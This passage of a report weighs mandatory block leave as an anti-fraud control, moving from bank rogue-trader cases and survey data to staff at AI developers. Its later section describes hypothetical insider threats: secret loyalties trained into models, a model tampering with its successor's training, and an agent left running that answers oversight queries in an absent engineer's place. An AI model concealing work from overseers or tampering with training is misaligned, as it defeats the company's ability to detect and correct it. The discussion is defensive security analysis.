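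Forging paper statements was the only task that tied anyone to the office, and banks now send far fewer paper statements. If Bankers Trust had emailed its statements to Iguchi, he could have altered them from a hotel. The belief that fraud requires constant presence made more sense when records were kept in ledgers and post arrived on a desk. Today, leave won't interrupt most trading frauds unless the bank also cuts off the trader's access.

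A bank that does this can stop a lone trader from replacing false trades, but the trader can still prepare ones before leaving that won't need attention during the leave. Kerviel's forwards inside the group and Rusnak's month-long options could both have lasted through a well-timed two-week absence. Block leave works better against entries that need attention every few days, such as most of Kerviel's placeholders, and against schemes that produce a steady flow of questions. Even then, someone has to pursue the questions. Staff at both banks spent years accepting poor answers from traders who were present, and might have accepted a stand-in's honest guess that the entry was a mistake.

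Accomplices are harder to deal with than remote access. The bank can switch off a log-on, but it cannot easily tell which of the trader's colleagues would do a favour without asking why. A supervisor is the most awkward accomplice, because supervisors often choose the stand-in. Bloomberg mentions an earlier case in Singapore. A trader at a subsidiary of Mitsui, another Japanese trading group, lost $81 million in hidden trades in naphtha, an oil product, and he and his supervisor both went to prison. If a supervisor is helping to hide the losses, sending the trader on leave may achieve little unless someone from outside the desk takes over the book.

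## What the data say about whether forced leave works

John Rusnak's fraud went undetected while he was on vacation, and Jérôme Kerviel could probably have kept his false trades hidden through two weeks of leave if he had timed it well. But a few famous cases can't show how often leave works, because banks that catch a trader early rarely make the news.

People who favour block leave claim that sending staff away prevents fraud or cuts it short, and that refusing to go is a warning sign. Either claim could be true without the other. Leave might expose many frauds even if most fraudsters go on holiday without complaint, and a refusal might be a useful clue even if leave exposed nothing.

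### The fraud examiners' survey

The data closest to a test of whether leave shortens fraud come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), which surveys its certified investigators every two years. For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), each investigator described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025 in which an insider defrauded an employer. ACFE received 10,276 responses and used 2,402, from 143 countries and territories. It kept only cases in which the investigation was complete and the investigator was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud.

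Only 27 per cent of the victim organisations had job rotation or mandatory vacations at the time of the fraud. Their median loss was $65,000, and the median fraud lasted eight months. At organisations without the control, the median loss was $128,000 and the median fraud lasted 12 months. A bank manager reading this might conclude that forced leave halves losses, but the same comparison makes almost every control look good:

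| Control | Share of organisations with it | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | 27% | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
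| Employee support programmes | 63% | $80,000 | $125,000 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 months | 18 months |

ACFE asked about 18 controls, and the median loss was lower with every one of them. Organisations with a code of conduct lost half as much as those without one, and discovered the fraud six months sooner. The code can hardly have done that by itself. More likely, organisations without one have neglected other things too, such as checking their accounts. The similar figure for rotation and leave is therefore weak evidence that either of them works.

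This problem is probably worse for leave than for most controls, because few organisations use leave and those that do are likely to have most of the common controls too. Their $65,000 median is the lowest for any of the 18 controls, but it may reflect all their controls together rather than leave alone. A fairer comparison would match organisations whose controls were the same except for leave.

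Organisation size is a less convincing explanation. Of organisations with at least 100 employees, 32 per cent used rotation or leave, against 8 per cent of smaller ones. But the median loss ranged only from $100,000 to $126,000 across ACFE's four size groups, so differences in size could not easily explain the gap between $65,000 and $128,000.

The type of business may matter more, at least for duration. Frauds at banks and other financial firms lasted a median of eight months, against 12 for all cases. The medians were also eight months for organisations with rotation or leave and 12 for those without. If banks make up a large part of the group that uses the control, the survey may partly be comparing banks with everyone else. Banks might find fraud sooner because they send people on leave, or because they reconcile their accounts every day and their customers complain when money goes missing.

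The survey also covers only discovered frauds, which can make a control look better or worse than it is. Suppose a bank without compulsory leave discovers three frauds, of $50,000, $128,000 and $400,000. The median is $128,000. It then introduces leave, which exposes two thefts, of $20,000 and $30,000, that nobody would otherwise have noticed. The median of all five is $50,000, although the three larger frauds are the same size as before. Finding the small thefts is worthwhile, but the bank would be wrong to think that leave had more than halved the cost of a typical fraud. The survey could also understate the benefit of leave, since it omits frauds that employees did not commit because they feared a stand-in would find them.

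The ACFE survey counts job rotation and mandatory vacation as one control, although they can have different effects. Alvord's preparations, for example, covered a vacation but would not have fooled a permanent successor. The survey's figures could come entirely from rotation, with leave adding nothing, or the reverse.

ACFE asked which controls the victim organisation had, not whether it applied them to the thief. A bank that sends its tellers on leave every year could therefore count as using the control even if the thief was an exempt manager. Cases like the one at Woori Bank, which never ordered the thief to take leave, would make leave look less effective than it is when a bank enforces it.

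The survey also does not give the number of frauds discovered during an absence. Tips exposed 43 per cent of all the frauds in the survey, and employees provided more than half of the tips. The other categories of detection include internal audit, management review, account reconciliation and accident. If a stand-in noticed something odd and told the head of the desk, the investigator would probably have recorded it as a tip. Cramer's count for 1951 had a category for absence, but it did not separate leave from other absences.

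### What happens when a successor takes over

Studies of job rotation have stronger designs because they compare how the same kind of employee behaves with and without the prospect of being replaced. In rotation, unlike leave, the successor keeps the work, but both rely on another person seeing what the employee has been doing.

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, studied loan officers at a commercial bank that routinely reassigned them to different borrowers. The officers' job included reporting how likely each borrower was to repay. An officer who had approved a bad loan had a reason not to report it, because it would reflect badly on their judgement. Officers' reports became more accurate when they expected to be rotated.

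In a 2008 draft, Hertzberg and colleagues found that these reports also contained more bad news about repayment. They attributed the change to the officers' concern for their careers. Reporting a bad loan of their own hurt officers' prospects, but less than having a successor expose it. Officers who knew that a colleague would soon see the file were therefore better off reporting the problem first.

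This is good evidence that people become more candid when they expect someone to take over their work, and it supports the idea that block leave can deter concealment as well as expose it. But the incentive is probably weaker for leave. A successor who inherits a bad loan will get the blame for it later and so has good reason to report it at once, whereas a stand-in can keep quiet for two weeks and hand the problem back. The officers could also report the bad news they were hiding without ending their careers. A trader who has entered fictitious trades cannot save her career by confessing before her leave, so she is more likely to spend the week before it preparing her book so that the stand-in won't notice them.

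Rotation can also hurt performance. *Costs of Job Rotation* found this in loan records from a bank that had to rotate its loan officers. The problem arises from soft information, which is knowledge that nobody else can verify, such as an officer's impression of a borrower's character. If a loan goes bad after a handover, the bank can't tell whether the first officer chose badly or the second neglected the borrower. Each can blame the other, so both have less reason to work hard.

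This should be less of a problem for block leave. The absence is short, and the bank's systems log who entered each trade and when, so managers can usually tell the trader's decisions from the stand-in's. It could still be a problem for a book of rarely traded options whose value depends on the trader's opinion.

Laboratory experiments have tested staff rotation as a safeguard against bribery, which is very hard to measure in real life. The German federal government rotates staff to prevent bribery. In *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, Abbink (2004) had volunteers play a game in pairs, with one as a potential briber and the other as a public official. Some pairs stayed together throughout, while other volunteers got a new, randomly chosen partner each round. Changing partners significantly reduced both the size of the bribes and the number of inefficient decisions that officials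 made because of them.

Later experiments mostly agree, but differ on who changes their behaviour. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle*, where officials had committed themselves to returning the favour for a bribe, rotation did not change the proportion of firms that offered one, but it reduced the share of bribes that officials accepted and the number of bad decisions that followed. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* reports that officials in both countries were less likely to return the favour to a stranger than to a regular partner. The Germans playing firms seem to have expected this, since they offered strangers fewer and smaller bribes.

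These results provide little evidence about traders who hide losses alone. Rotation separates the two people who must rely on each other for bribery to work, but a trader replacing a fictitious trade doesn't need a partner's trust. Even if she has an accomplice at the next desk, two weeks' leave won't end the relationship, because she returns to the same colleague. The experiments therefore support permanent reassignment more strongly than two weeks' leave.

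### How long frauds run before anyone finds them

Yearly leave can expose a fraud only if the fraud is still running when the leave begins. Estimates of how long frauds last differ enormously:

| Source | Frauds covered | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Cummings and colleagues | 47 American insider cases, nearly all ending in conviction | Almost 32 months on average |
| ACFE | Cases of all kinds that investigators chose as their largest | 12 months (median) |
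| Curti and Mihov | Internal fraud at 38 large American banks | 33 days on average, or 172 days if larger losses count for more |

The longest estimate comes from Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues (2012) at CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. Their *Insider Threat Study* used United States Secret Service case files, and 47 of its 67 insider cases had the dates needed to work out a timeline. They warn that prosecuted cases may be unusual, since employers often don't pursue small thefts or cases that would embarrass them. They also left out simple thefts from cash drawers, which an employer might notice the same evening.

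*Catch the Thief!* (Curti and Mihov, 2020) uses confidential reports that large banks file with the Federal Reserve. The data include more than 17.5 million losses between 2000 and 2016, most of them from fraud by outsiders. Internal fraud made up about 10 per cent of the money lost. Because the banks reported small incidents as well as large ones, the data give a much better picture of ordinary fraud than criminal cases do, although they still leave out any fraud the banks had not discovered.

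The gap between 33 and 172 days matters for block leave. The 33-day average counts every fraud equally, while the 172-day average weights each fraud by the money lost, so a $10 million trading loss counts 10,000 times as much as a $1,000 theft. Large internal frauds evidently last much longer than small ones.

If everyone at a bank takes one leave a year, on a date unrelated to any fraud, a fraud that would otherwise last 33 days has a chance of roughly 33 in 365, or 9 per cent, of still being under way when the leave starts. For 172 days the chance is about 47 per cent. These are upper limits when applied to averages, because a ten-year fraud raises the average a lot, but its chance of overlapping with a leave can't exceed 100 per cent. So at most about 9 per cent of the internal frauds, accounting for at most about 47 per cent of the money, would still have been under way when a yearly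 leave started.

Leave can therefore add little against the many small frauds that a large bank discovers within weeks. It is useful mainly against the few that last for many months, which are also the expensive ones. The calculation may slightly understate the value of leave, because many of the banks in the data presumably already had a two-week policy, in line with the Federal Reserve's guidance. Some frauds may have ended quickly because the employee went on holiday.

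The long-running cases are less encouraging. A fraud that lasts 32 months spans two or three annual leaves. Either the employees stayed at work or their absences didn't expose the fraud, and the averages don't show which. Cummings and colleagues found that managers' frauds lasted 33 months on average and other employees' 18. (These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall average of 32, perhaps because different cases had usable dates.) Among the other employees, six accountants went undetected for an average of 41 months, compared with ten months for 14 customer service staff. A bank that exempts managers and accountants from mandatory leave because they are hard to replace would be exempting the people whose frauds last longest.

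The slow frauds also involved surprisingly few thefts. One insider stole 756 times in 47 months, or about once every two days, but the other cases that lasted at least 32 months averaged 58 thefts each, or at most about one every two and a half weeks. Many of these insiders could have taken two weeks off without missing a theft. They might still have missed work needed to hide the fraud, since a clerk who steals once a month may alter records every day.

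The data also conflict on how often a fraudster has a colleague who can keep the fraud hidden during leave. Cummings and colleagues found only one case in which insiders colluded. In ACFE's survey, nearly half of all cases involved more than one person, and in about half of those, or roughly a quarter of all cases, the partner was another employee. The samples explain some of the difference, because ACFE includes corruption, which often takes two people, while Cummings and colleagues chose frauds that used a computer system. But ACFE's figures suggest that accomplices are common enough to be a concern. Block leave is best suited to catching people who act alone, and they typically steal less. The median loss was $55,000 in those cases and $200,000 when employees worked together.

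### What a refused holiday reveals

ACFE also asked investigators whether the fraudster had shown any of 20 kinds of suspicious behaviour. Refusing to take vacations, a warning sign often mentioned in advice to banks, was not among the eight most common. It appeared in between 2 and 8 per cent of cases, whereas 39 per cent of fraudsters were living beyond their means.

Fraudsters who did refuse to take holidays caused larger losses. ACFE puts their median loss at $250,000, against $104,000 for all cases, and their frauds lasted a median of at least 18 months. Staying at work may explain part of the difference by letting them steal more. But long frauds would produce more refusals even if refusing did nothing to help conceal them, because someone whose fraud lasts three years has more chances to refuse a holiday than someone whose fraud lasts three months. Investigators also reported these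 refusals after they knew the person was guilty, when an unused holiday looks more suspicious.

The survey contains no honest employees, so it can't show whether refusing leave distinguishes thieves from anyone else. A worked example using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why this matters. Only one of its figures draws on the survey, and the rest are assumptions:

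- A bank has 20,000 staff in sensitive positions.
- One in 1,000 of them, or 20 people, is hiding a fraud.
- Of those hiding a fraud, 5 per cent refuse to take leave. This is the middle of the range that ACFE's figures allow.
- Of the honest staff, 2 per cent refuse too, because they are ambitious, short of cover or unhappy at home.

The bank investigates everyone who refuses. It flags one of the 20 fraudsters and about 400 of the 19,980 honest people. The chance that a flagged person is a fraudster is

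(0.001 × 0.05) ÷ (0.001 × 0.05 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.0025,

or about one in 400. That is two and a half times the chance for an employee picked at random, so the refusal does carry some information. But the bank has 400 innocent people to interview and has still missed 19 of the 20 fraudsters.

The result depends heavily on how many honest people refuse, which is the figure that nobody asked about in the survey:

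| Honest staff who refuse leave | Honest people flagged | Fraudsters flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 | 1 | 1 in 101 |
| 2% | 400 | 1 | 1 in 401 |
| 5% | 999 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1,998 | 1 | 1 in 1,999 |

If 5 per cent of honest people refuse leave, the bank learns nothing from a refusal, because someone who refuses is no more likely to be a fraudster than anyone else. If 10 per cent of honest people refuse, those who refuse are less likely to be fraudsters than those who take leave. A 10 per cent refusal rate is plausible on a trading floor where long hours win promotion.

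A strict leave rule would make a refusal more informative. Many honest traders will skip leave when it is optional, but few will have a reason to keep arguing if the bank requires it, gives the dates in advance and provides a stand-in. A bank with such a rule moves closer to the top row of the table.

Combining a refusal with another sign helps more. Suppose that 30 per cent of fraudsters and 1 per cent of honest staff cancel an unusual number of trades, and that in each group this is unrelated to whether someone takes leave. Only about four of the 400 honest people who refused leave would also show the second sign. The chance that someone with both signs is a fraudster rises to about 7 per cent. In practice the gain would be smaller, since a very busy trader may both cancel more trades and skip more holidays. The bank would also catch fewer fraudsters this way, because most fraudsters who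 refuse leave wouldn't show the second sign.

### The 315 people whom Société Générale examined

After the Kerviel fraud, Société Générale's inspectors carried out a search of this kind across the bank's trading businesses in Europe, the Americas and Asia, looking for anyone using the same methods. They searched for suspicious transactions, such as trades with a delayed start that someone entered and then cancelled. They also looked for people who combined several warning signs, including low absence, letters from stock exchanges, unusual growth in profits, a portfolio that no colleague shared, and a move to the trading floor by someone who knew the bank's checks well.

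The inspectors found 315 people who needed a closer look. Of these, 179 worked in the equities and derivatives division, where Kerviel had worked, and made up about 13 per cent of its 1,365 staff. The inspectors interviewed these 315 people, their managers and the support staff, and checked the trades. They found nobody else using Kerviel's methods.

The search suggests that even a combination of signs mostly picks out innocent people. If one in 100 of those examined had been using Kerviel's methods, and the inspectors would have recognised every case, the chance of finding none among 315 would have been about 4 per cent, so the true proportion was probably below one in 100. But the inspectors were looking for one particular kind of fraud, and a trader who hid losses in another way might have passed. The bank also did not say how many of the 315 it had picked for low absence, so the result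 does not show that low absence is a useless sign.

False alarms do much less harm when the response is leave instead of an investigation. Interviewing 400 people about a possible fraud would upset most of them and take months, whereas sending them on leave they were already due accuses nobody. Refusing to take leave is therefore a good reason to insist on it, even though the refusal is too weak a sign to justify suspicion.

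### A trial that would settle the matter

To find out whether forced leave reduces fraud, a bank or regulator could introduce it in some branches before others. Comparing one bank before and after a change would not be enough, because banks tend to tighten their rules after a scandal, when everyone is more alert. A drop in fraud caused by that alertness would be wrongly attributed to the leave.

Suppose a bank with 200 branches plans to introduce unannounced leave. It divides the branches at random into four groups of 50, and a new group starts every six months. The branches still waiting show what would have happened without leave. If the bank installs new accounting software in all the branches at once in the second year, the software's effects can't be mistaken for those of the leave.

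The bank would also need to separate the effect of the absence from the effect of the extra scrutiny that comes with it. In South Korea, for example, the audit that accompanies ordered leave might find just as much if the employee stayed at work. To test this, the bank could run the same audits at half of the waiting branches without sending anyone away. If those audits uncovered as many frauds as were found at the branches using leave, the bank could keep the audits and let people choose their own holidays.

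Counting the frauds discovered would be misleading at first, because successful leave should increase the number in its first year by exposing schemes that were already running. If leave also deters people, the number should fall later. Inspectors would have to work out from the records when each fraud began, and compare how many started after the leave came in and how long they lasted. At the end, before the last group starts, they should search every branch equally thoroughly, so that they don't record a waiting branch as free of fraud when its fraud hasn't been discovered.

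Forced leave is hard to test mainly because fraud is rare. If one employee in 1,000 starts a fraud each year and leave cuts that by half, a trial would need to follow roughly 46,000 employees with forced leave and 46,000 without it for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Even a bank as large as Woori would need about eight years to do this alone. A national regulator could do it much faster. If India had randomly staggered its 2021 deadline for unannounced leave over two years, it would have spent very little and produced the best evidence on the subject.

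A single bank can more cheaply test how often its stand-ins notice problems. With senior management's approval, its auditors could place harmless false trades in the books of 100 traders who are about to go on leave and count how many the stand-ins question. Every argument for block leave depends on stand-ins noticing problems, so the result would be useful even though it would not show whether leave deters anyone. ACFE could also ask its investigators whether the fraudster was away when the fraud came to light, and how much leave he or she had taken in the year before.

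## Could forced absence work for staff at AI developers?

No AI developer, government body or security researcher appears to have publicly proposed or adopted block leave for the people who build advanced AI systems. The case for it therefore rests on analogy with banks. A developer could have an undisclosed policy. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide to what AI companies should tell regulators, recommends that companies describe their defences against insiders in a confidential annex, because a malicious employee could exploit a published description.

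The nearest published advice is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard that security staff at AI developers helped to shape. It calls for two authorised people to approve critical operations on the most powerful models. It also repeats advice from NIST, the American standards agency, that organisations consider rotating this duty to make collusion harder. The rotation covers only that task, and the draft's sections on access and personnel don't mention compulsory leave, though they leave many details to a separate framework.

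Study materials for computer-security certificates cover compulsory leave. CertMike's *Job Rotation and Mandatory Vacations* discusses it alongside rotation. MindMesh Academy's study guide *Personnel safety and insider threat* lists it among the controls for staff in sensitive positions and treats a refusal to take vacation as a warning sign. Study guides are weak evidence of what companies do, but New York's banking regulator already recommends that banks' absence policies cover people with privileged access to information systems, and AI developers employ many people with such access.

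### The insiders who worry security researchers

A dishonest bank employee usually wants to get money or hide a loss. An employee of an AI developer might copy a model, use it for something the company forbids, or secretly change how it behaves. The most valuable thing to copy is the model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the company's permission.

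In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) worry most about secret changes. The most sophisticated kind is a secret loyalty, in which someone trains a model to advance their own interests while it seems to work normally for everyone else. In June 2026 Banerjee and Aarne judged that models were not yet capable of this but might be soon. They consider foreign governments the most likely culprits and insiders moderately likely, though the two overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. Among insiders, they worry about executives because of their authority, and about junior researchers and engineers because they work directly with training data and weights and their actions attract less notice.

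Developers admit that they can't yet stop the most capable insiders. In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic, a leading developer, wrote that sophisticated insiders were outside the scope of its ASL-3 security standard and that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025) said that no company then met the third of the five security levels that the research institute RAND has defined for AI developers. A company at that level could probably thwart insiders.

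Researchers have proposed many other safeguards. Thiergart and colleagues would assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. Staff at the top level would undergo new checks every 13 months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that companies report how many people have each kind of access, whether they log every use of an internal model, and which operations need more than one person's approval. It sorts evidence about insiders by means, motive and opportunity. Block leave would mainly reduce opportunity, although an employee who expects a colleague to look through her work may also have less motive to misbehave.

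Staff controls compete with many other projects for attention. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* makes personnel security one of five strands of a proposed national programme. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts. Its agenda includes better staff vetting, but none of the ten priorities that participants ranked highest is mainly about personnel.

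### Which schemes would an absence interrupt?

Leave is useful against a scheme that needs upkeep. Nobody has published data on how often wrongdoing at AI developers does, so this table relies on reasoning alone:

| What the insider does | Does it need upkeep? | What two weeks' absence might achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the company's computing power for a private purpose | Usually, because someone will ask what the work is for | Expose it, if the question reaches a stand-in |
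| Hides bad test results | Sometimes, because each new version brings new tests | Expose it, if the leave covers a round of tests |
| Passes secrets to an outsider over many months | Little, but it needs continued access | Interrupt it without exposing it |
| Copies a model's weights once | No | Nothing |
| Trains a secret loyalty into a model | Not once training is over | Nothing, unless the leave covers the training |

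Suppose an engineer uses the company's processors for a private project and books the time to an approved experiment. Every Monday the team that manages the processors asks project leaders about any work that has gone over its budget, and she replies that the experiment is taking longer than expected. When she is on leave, the question goes to her stand-in, who looks for the experiment's results to justify the extra time and finds none.

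Forced absence is less certain to expose hidden test results. Suppose a manager leaves a failed safety test out of the report on a new model. Once her colleagues have accepted the report, she doesn't have to do anything more to keep that result hidden. But the next version may well fail the same test, and she has to be there to leave it out again. If a new version arrives every month, two weeks' leave could easily miss the tests, as it can miss a bank's month-end checks. The company could schedule her leave during the tests, but that is when her team would least want her away.

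Forced leave does little to stop someone who can copy a model's weights in one evening, but other security measures could make the copying take longer. Thiergart and colleagues propose physically limiting how fast data can leave the most protected computers. If such a limit stretched the copying over 100 days, one leave a year at a random date would have about a 27 per cent chance of starting during the theft. Cutting off the thief's access would then stop the copying, unless a program carried on without her. Even so, a company with such a limit would probably do better to monitor the data leaving its computers than to rely on leave.

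A secret loyalty stays in the model while the person who put it there is away. It may need renewing when the company trains a successor, perhaps many months later. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a model with goals its developers did not intend might tamper with the training of the next one. A model with a secret loyalty could presumably do the same, so the employee would not need to be there to renew it. Leave could keep an employee from tampering in the first place, much as two weeks away in January 2008 would have kept Jérôme Kerviel from building most of his last position. But the leave would have to fall in the right two weeks of a process that may last much longer.

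### What the absence would require

Mandatory leave at a bank works only if the bank cuts the absent person's access, finds a competent stand-in, stops colleagues from acting on the person's instructions and keeps records that reveal discrepancies. An AI developer would meet some of these conditions more easily than a bank does.

Blocking access could become the easiest part of enforcing an absence. Under the draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues, the most sensitive work takes place in secure rooms on a network with no outside connection, so an employee could not log on from home. But the group behind the draft wants developers to be able to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice at leading developers falls short of it. Until then, a developer would have to block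 every way of connecting from outside. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, from the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University, advises organisations to monitor and control remote access from all devices, including mobile ones.

Switching off an engineer's account can break things. If the nightly tests run under her personal account, they will stop on the first night of her leave. The company should want to know this, because the tests would also stop if she resigned. It can then move the tests to a team account and use the fortnight to look for permissions she no longer needs.

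Finding a stand-in is a bigger problem. A bank can usually find another currency trader, but a developer may have only two or three people who understand a particular part of its training process. The draft standard makes the shortage worse for the people who look after model weights, because it requires two authorised people to be present in a secure room at all times. If three people were authorised and each took two weeks away at a different time, only two would remain for six weeks of the year. If either caught flu then, work in the room would stop. Authorising a fourth person would solve the problem, but would also add another person who could steal the weights.

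Stand-ins can also accumulate access. CertMike warns that staff who rotate through several jobs tend to collect more privileges than their current work requires. An engineer who covers for three colleagues in a year could end up able to start a training run, approve it and change the record of it. Each stand-in's extra access should expire on the day the absent colleague returns.

Even a good stand-in can only detect misconduct if there is a discrepancy to notice. An outside bank exposes a trader's fake forward contract by saying it has no such trade. Nobody outside an AI developer confirms that an experiment took place, so the company has to create its own discrepancies for the stand-in to find.

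Banerjee and Aarne describe some records that would help. A company can compute a hash of a model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and use it to check that the model customers are using matches the version it approved. It can also log who approved a model's release and what testing took place. Models in training are harder to check. Their weights keep changing, so there is no fixed version to compare them with, and a full record of each step would probably take too much storage.

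The stand-in could instead repeat some of the absent person's tests. If she reported that a model refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests and he finds that it refuses only 80, he has a reason to ask questions. Expecting a repeat might also keep her honest, as expecting a successor did for the loan officers Hertzberg and colleagues studied. But the company might achieve nearly as much by having a second team repeat the tests while she is still at work.

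Stand-ins could also miss far more in a research group than on a trading floor, because honest experiments often fail. A bank clerk who learns that a trade doesn't exist knows that something is wrong. A researcher who can't reproduce a colleague's result may think that he made a mistake himself or that the original result was luck, so it isn't obvious when he should call the security team.

Like a bank, a developer could test whether stand-ins notice errors by planting a few harmless ones in the work of people about to go on holiday. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* holds that claims about limited opportunity are strongest when a company regularly tries to defeat its own controls. If the stand-ins question only two errors out of 50, the company should improve its records before considering compulsory leave.

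### Agents that stay at work

An AI agent is a model that carries out a series of actions, such as writing code and running experiments, with little supervision. An employee can leave agents running when she goes home. John Rusnak had to trade during his vacations to keep up his scheme, but an engineer with agents might not have to do anything during hers.

Suppose the engineer with the private project sets up an agent on Friday afternoon to look after her experiments. The company blocks her log-on that evening, but the agent has its own account. When the question about the budget arrives on Monday, the agent replies with the reason she gave last time, so the stand-in never sees the question. An agent would probably also have avoided the mistake about the length of February that made the New Orleans programmer's software fail.

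The agent could do harm without bad intentions. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that AI models will pose the same insider risks as human staff, and it uses an American government definition under which an insider can do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". An agent that follows an absent engineer's instructions in good faith is much like an assistant who enters whatever an absent trader asks for by telephone.

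A developer would therefore have to pause the employee's agents while she is away, or transfer them to her stand-in along with their instructions. To do this, it would need a list of every agent that works for her, including those that other agents started. It would also have to stop them from accepting new orders from her, either directly or through a colleague. In the survey by Gekker and colleagues, detailed permissions for AI agents ranked third among the most important priorities. A company that had built such a permission system for other reasons would already have much of what it needed.

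In one way, agents are easier to deal with than human accomplices. A developer can suspend an agent in seconds, and if it keeps good logs, the stand-in can read every instruction the agent received. Cramer's bank had no such way to stop the bookkeeper's friend or review the favours he had done. For some schemes, those logs might be the most useful thing the leave produced. But the stand-in needs time to read them, and may be tempted to ask another agent for a summary. If the absent employee set up that agent too, the company still has no independent check on the employee's work.

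The problem grows as AI does more of the work. Blocking the log-on of someone who mainly directs AI agents stops only a small part of the work done in her name. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all of his code contributions in December 2025 (Banerjee and Aarne). An open letter reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* says that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

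Companies could measure how much of the work agents do. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* suggests comparing what a developer spends on running models for research with what it pays its human researchers. It also suggests comparing the computing power used for experiments designed by people with that used for experiments designed by models. A developer considering block leave could make the same comparisons for each sensitive position. If agents do 5 per cent of one person's work and 95 per cent of another's, putting the two on leave tests very different things.

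A developer could put an AI model on leave by giving its job to a different model for two weeks and seeing whether anything odd turned up. This would adapt a suggestion by Banerjee and Aarne that a government buy models from several developers so that its employees can use each model to check the others' work. The replacement would have to be different enough not to share the first model's faults, and a model from the same company might have been trained on the same tampered data. A rival's model would be a better replacement, but few developers would want to give a rival's model access to their most valuable code.

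### Who could send the chief executive away?

Executives have the most power to misuse an AI system and are the hardest to put on leave. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews meant to catch them. They cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as companies where concentrated power without accountability created serious risks.

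Oklahoma's rule for banks covers every officer, so in principle even a bank's president must take leave. A board could impose the same rule at an AI developer, but only if it had power over the chief executive. If the chief executive controlled the board, the rule would bind everyone except the chief executive, who has the most authority.

An executive would also have to maintain a scheme differently, by managing other people. A chief executive who wanted a model to serve his own interests would probably ask an engineer to alter the training data, give her a plausible reason and discourage questions. Two weeks without contact from him might give the engineer a chance to raise her doubts with somebody else. This would work only if she knew whom to tell and believed that person would still protect her after the executive returned.

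Under Singapore's guidelines for financial firms, supervisors who are on leave should not give staff operational instructions. An AI developer would have to apply this to AI agents as well, because an executive might use autonomous agents to advance personal interests, a possibility Banerjee and Aarne raise. Someone who does not answer to the chief executive would need the power to pause those agents and read their instructions.

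The draft standard shows how hard it can be to find such a person inside a company. It lets a developer's own chief security officer, or the manager of a site's security, certify its secure rooms. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with certification by a government. A security chief whom the chief executive can dismiss would be in an even weaker position to enforce the chief executive's leave. An outside auditor who reported to the board or a regulator would probably enforce it better.

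### What the company would lose and gain

If a developer sent each of 300 people in sensitive positions away for ten working days, they would be absent for 3,000 days in total, or about 12 years of work for one person. The developer would lose less time than that, because most of them would have taken some of those days as holiday anyway. But some absences would be much more disruptive than others. If one of three people who understand a training run is away for two weeks of a three-month project, the company loses her for about 15 per cent of it, and her colleagues may have to delay a decision that hundreds of other people are waiting for.

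Competition makes managers less willing to accept such delays. An exhausted researcher may welcome two weeks off, but her manager will think about what a rival could do in that time. According to thezvi, 1,224 employees of leading AI developers signed the open letter, which calls for the ability to pace the development of frontier AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. This suggests that developers can see some value in going more slowly. But a company that would slow down together with its rivals might still refuse to send its best engineers home if its rivals didn't do the same.

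The argument for accepting the disruption is that the company will lose these people at some point anyway. A rival may hire one of them, and another may fall ill in the middle of a training run. If a project can't survive two planned weeks without someone, it will struggle much more when she resigns. Preparing for leave forces her to write down what she knows, and the leave shows whether the notes are good enough. The company benefits even if all its employees are honest, which is probably why managers would find this reason for leave easier to defend than a search for spies.

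AI agents could make it easier to cover for an absent specialist, since a stand-in can do more of her work with capable agents than he could alone. The company should give him agents that she did not set up, even though hers would be quicker at first.

An AI developer would learn very little at first from staff refusing to take leave. Many researchers work long hours because they find the work exciting or believe it is urgent, so plenty of honest people would ask to postpone their leave. As at a bank, a refusal would mean more once the company had made the leave compulsory.

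A developer could try block leave first with the people who look after model weights and those who sign off safety tests. Both groups are probably small, and their work produces records that a stand-in can check. The draft standard would already have the company repeat background checks on its most trusted staff every 13 months, so it could schedule each person's leave for the same time and examine her recent work while she was away. She could then guess roughly when her leave was due, so in some years the company might bring it forward by a few months without warning her.
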